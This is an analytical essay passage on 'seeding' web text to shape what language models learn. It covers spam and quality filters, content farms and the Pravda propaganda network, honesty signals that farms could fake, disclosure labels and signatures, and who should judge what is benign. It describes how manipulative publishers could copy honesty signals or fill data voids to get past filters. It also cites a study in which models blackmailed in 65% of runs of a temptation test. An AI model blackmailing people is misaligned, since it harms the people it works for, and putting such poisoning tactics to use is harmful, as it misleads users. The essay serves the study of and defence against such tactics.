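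The programmer's site is likely to do badly in Google Search. According to PPC Land, Google told its quality raters in April 2025 to look for pages whose main content is AI-generated and consider giving them the lowest rating. Google also asks sites to keep mass-produced pages out of its index. The programmer loses little by complying, because he wanted to reach training corpora and can still allow the crawlers that collect text for them.

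The campaign's pages are the hardest to judge under the spam rules. They probably comply with Google's guidance if the 100 pages answer 100 different questions that parents ask, but probably don't if 60 of them are rewordings of whether vouchers hurt rural schools. Google's rule depends on the publisher's primary purpose, so the campaign would weaken its position by stating openly that it wrote the pages so that chatbots would repeat its answers. That statement would give Google's reviewers better evidence of an intent to manipulate than they would ever get from a content farm. The campaign could still argue that the rule covers only pages that offer readers little.

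### The filters don't observe motive

The outcomes in the table would be the same if four liars had published the same text on the same sites in the same number of copies. For example, a foreign ministry could be secretly paying the essayist, and the agency behind the vaccine page could privately doubt what it publishes.

The filters respond to how much a publisher produces, how often the text recurs, how it is written, what it is about and how well known the site is. Each of these is correlated with manipulation to some degree, but a publisher's motives affect the outcome only if a person has investigated them beforehand. For example, VIGINUM investigated the Pravda network, and a developer who blocks the network's sites is relying on that work. Google's human reviewers can also look into who is behind a site. Neither method could cover more than a tiny fraction of the web.

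A public-spirited project that publishes in bulk therefore has to pass filters meant for spam, while an essay that looks like ordinary journalism gets through. But a single essay on a widely discussed subject will hardly change a model.

Some evidence suggests that the text that influences a model most is also the text that filters are most likely to reject. Aaron Silverbook's 5,000 real novels inspired the second case. His second progress report, *Special Persona Training*, describes an experiment with his later stories about a benevolent being. The stories helped a little, but tentative results suggested that dense, repetitive statements that such beings are always good worked better. He concludes that his stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy and not repetitive enough to train a model well. If he is right, a seeder who writes for models rather than people will produce text that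 people would not want to read and a near-duplicate filter would remove.

Honest seeding, like propaganda, can get past the defences when it fills a data void, a topic on which little else has been published. A chemist who publishes the only test of a town's water needs just one page on one site, so most filters would not catch it.

### Signals that a content farm could copy

One reply is that honest seeders differ from content farms in ways a filter could check. They sign their work, keep to one website, have human readers and say what they are doing. A developer could keep the pages that show these signs.

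How much a sign is worth depends on how many content farms show it too:

odds of honesty with the sign = odds before × (share of honest seeders who show it / share of content farms that show it)

Suppose that honest seeders and content farms are equally common, and that 80% of the honest seeders name a real-looking author while 10% of the farms do. A named author then raises the odds that a source is honest from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89%. Once developers start to reward named authors, the farms will add them. When 80% of farms name one, the odds return to 1:1 and a named author no longer helps to tell the two groups apart. A sign of honesty therefore stays useful only if it is hard for content farms to copy.

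| Sign | Cost to a content farm | Honest seeders who lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Named author | Almost nothing for an invented person, a lot for a real one whose record someone checks | Pseudonymous writers and people who would be in danger |
| One website | Moderate, because the farm gives up the appearance of independent sources | The health agency |
| Human readers | Little for fake visits, a lot for real ones | Anyone who has just started |
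| Disclosure of purpose and funding | Almost nothing if nobody checks | People who never thought of their writing as seeding |
| A long publishing history | High, unless the farm takes over an old site | Anyone new |

A name on the page is the weakest of these, because language models can write an author's biography as easily as an article. Checking that the author exists would help, but it would exclude pseudonymous writers such as Gwern and Russians who hide their names because they could be imprisoned for criticising the war.

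Keeping to one website is a bigger disadvantage for a content farm than for an honest publisher. Using many sites makes one source look like several and lets the farm keep publishing when a developer blocks one of them. However, keeping to one site doesn't show that a text is accurate. Thomas Germain's article about his hot-dog championship appeared on one site, under his own name, and was entirely false.

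Checking how many people read a site would expose the Pravda network, whose main English site had about a thousand visitors a month. But a corpus builder can't tell from an archived page how many people visited the site. The check could also count against honest pages, since the chemist's report may have had even fewer visitors in its first week, when the town most needed a chatbot to find it. A search company has better data on what people read, but using those data would also favour publishers who are already popular.

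An honest disclosure can get an article blocked. Few developers would let the factory's article through if it said "our press office wrote this so that chatbots will reassure you". A false disclosure carries no such risk, and chatbots may well treat it as true, as some did for a while when Germain claimed that his article was not satire. Someone therefore has to check disclosures, which isn't possible across millions of sites.

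A long history is probably the best sign on the list, because a site with ten years of archived pages about water chemistry is hard to produce quickly. But people can buy lapsed web addresses to exploit their old reputation. PPC Land notes that Google has had a separate spam rule against this practice, called expired domain abuse, since March 2024.

A newcomer can't have the signs that are hardest for a farm to acquire. The counter-claim is therefore right about established people and institutions, but the present filters mostly let them through anyway. It holds much less well for the chemist, who has no readers or publishing record, though a developer could check the chemist's name against a professional register.

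### Offering text openly

A seeder can also skip the filters by giving developers the text directly and letting them decide whether to use it. Silverbook's project moved in this direction. His funding proposal, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, described a public website as well as the books. If people enjoyed the site, they could pay about two dollars each to cover the computing, and the project would sustain itself. In the end he produced two open datasets, one of the novels and one of 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each.

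A labelled dataset avoids most of the objections to seeding, though developers can choose to ignore it. They know where it came from, can test its effect on a small model, and can leave it out of the next model. Nobody has to guess whether crawlers will collect the text or whether deduplication will remove copies of it.

Developers use outside datasets. For TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues supplemented their web text with specialist resources, including Tezaurs, a Latvian dictionary. An outsider who publishes a useful resource in a small language as a clean, documented dataset therefore has a realistic chance of getting it into a model's training data. However, a dictionary fills an obvious need, and nobody suspects it of promoting an agenda. Developers would be harder to persuade to use text written to change a model's values.

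In the best-documented case of a developer training on stories about good AI, the developer generated the text itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had language models write fiction about AIs that follow the company's published constitution for Claude, and other documents about the constitution. Anthropic trained models on this material before teaching them to chat. Just 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced bad behaviour in tests that tempt a model to act unethically. A larger set of documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail in one such test from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

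Those 14 million tokens are about a sixtieth of what Silverbook's novels contain, though the tests and models differ from those that Tice and colleagues used on the novels. *Claude is now alignment pretrained* presents Anthropic's work as an implementation of a method its writer had recommended for years, and notes that Silverbook took it up too. Anthropic may have arrived at the method independently. Either way, a persuasive blog post about which stories to write may have more effect than the stories themselves, with the advantage that the people it addresses can dispute it.

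For text on the open web, a disclosure standard could help. A page could carry a machine-readable label stating who paid for it, whether a model wrote it, and whether the publisher hopes to influence AI systems. Developers could then treat these pages as a separate group, but only honest publishers would fill in the label accurately. If developers dropped the labelled pages, they would punish candour, and if they favoured them, content farms would add the label with false details. Developers would therefore need to check any label that could gain a page more influence. By contrast, crawlers can honour a "no AI training" signal without checking it, because nobody gains influence by asking a developer to leave their text out.

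A digital signature is harder to fake. The publisher attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key could produce for that exact text, and anyone can verify it with a matching public key. This would help the health agency most. Software could recognise all 31 identical copies in each language as the agency's, keep the newest version and count them as one source when a chatbot weighs evidence. A corpus builder would have to check the signature before extracting the text from the page, because extraction discards most of the surrounding page code and can alter the text.

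A signature proves who published the text and that nobody has changed it. The factory could sign its article as easily as the chemist could sign hers. Signatures would help a developer act on a publisher's existing reputation, and they would make it riskier for an organisation to publish a lie under its own name, but the developer would still need another way to decide whose reputation to trust.

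### Later models and changing filters

Developers can filter the archive again for each new model, using new lists and classifiers. A page that got into one model's training data can therefore be left out of the next model's, even if its text hasn't changed.

The state media labels show how abruptly this could happen. Li and colleagues note that the 2025 reclassification of Voice of America's parent agency moved 58% of the American state media pages in English from independent to controlled, including articles that its journalists wrote in 2013. A developer who excluded controlled outlets from a corpus would have kept those articles in 2024 and dropped them in 2026. The change in control may be a good reason to distrust the agency's new articles, but not those written before it.

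A developer's goals can also change the outcome. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of text that best prepared small models for two common tests. For MMLU, a set of exam questions, the search more than doubled the share of health pages and left the share of FAQ pages about the same. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it cut health pages by about a fifth and FAQ pages by about four-fifths. A developer who switched tests could therefore add or remove most of the weight given to the agency's page and the campaign's answers.

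Content farms can also make a format look suspicious when honest sites use it. If 1,000 honest sites and 50 content farms publish long series of question-and-answer pages, only about 5% of these sites are farms, and a developer has little reason to distrust the format. If the number of farms rises to 5,000, the share becomes 83%. A classifier trained on the newer sites will learn to treat the format as a warning sign and will flag it throughout the archive, including in answers that a campaign posted years before the farms arrived.

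Developers could address this with crawl dates, because archives such as Common Crawl store the date each page was saved. A publisher can put a false date on an article but can't insert the article into a crawl from 2019. A developer could exempt pages saved before a pattern became common among farms, or judge each page by the standards of its own period. Either approach would protect early honest text, but not honest text from a newcomer who adopts the pattern today.

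Filters could also become looser. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they were trained long enough. Mohri and colleagues predict that a collection of 240 trillion tokens may work better without a standard set of filters once a developer can use about 10^30 arithmetic operations for training. That is tens of thousands of times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so it is unlikely to happen soon.

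If the prediction holds, later models could be trained on text that today's filters discard, which would benefit content farms along with everyone else. Mohri and colleagues judged success mainly by how well the models predicted text, which doesn't measure whether they learned to treat false claims as true. They concede that false text that looks like good text could do harm, but say they don't find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. In a data void, where little else has been written on a topic, even a small amount could do harm.

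### Who decides what is benign

Developers currently decide which honest seeders get through when they choose a classifier or word list, though they often don't frame the choice that way.

There is a good case for leaving the choice of what to filter with the developer. The developer is responsible for what its chatbot says and can test a text's effect before release, as Kutasov and colleagues did. It has no neutral option, because every filter favours some kinds of writing and using no filter favours whoever publishes the most. Secrecy also has some value, since a detailed public rulebook would show content farms what to change. As long as there are several developers, a writer whom one excludes may still reach another's model.

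The first argument against filtering benign seeding is that the developer may have a conflict of interest. An essay that argues for strict regulation of AI companies is benign seeding if its author is sincere and open about who she is, but the company filtering it is one of those she wants regulated. She would be unable to find out whether the company had removed her essay, or to appeal if it had. Google, by contrast, notifies site owners of some penalties and lets them appeal.

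A developer can also do harm without meaning to. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites research which found that classifiers trained on Wikipedia and a collection of popular web pages favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Such a classifier gives a rural school's newspaper a low score even if nobody decided to exclude it. If competing developers train their classifiers on similar examples, the newspaper will score badly with all of them.

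Letting governments decide would solve some of these problems but create worse ones. A regulator's ban is public, and an outlet can challenge it in court, as RT France did. But the Russian state would say that its war reports are benign and that Meduza's are not. Independent reviewers are a better option for hard cases, although they would disagree too. The two students in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues gave the same verdict on 85% of their sentences, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The researchers also asked them what harm removing the text could cause, which a quality score doesn't measure. Developers could usefully put the same question to people from the groups whose writing their filters remove most often.

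For factual claims, developers should probably check for independent evidence rather than try to decide who is benign. When a claim has no such evidence, the chatbot should say so. The factory's press officer may sign his article, mean well and sincerely believe that the water is safe, which would make his seeding as benign as the chemist's. But the residents need to know whether the water contains lead, and a laboratory can test for that without examining anyone's motives.

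Experiments can't settle which values a model should learn from 5,000 novels, so the developer has to make a judgement. The best safeguard is for it to publish what it added and why. Anthropic has published its constitution and described the stories it generated to teach that constitution, so critics can say which principles they dislike. Critics would be better placed if developers also reported how much text their filters remove, by type of publisher and by language.
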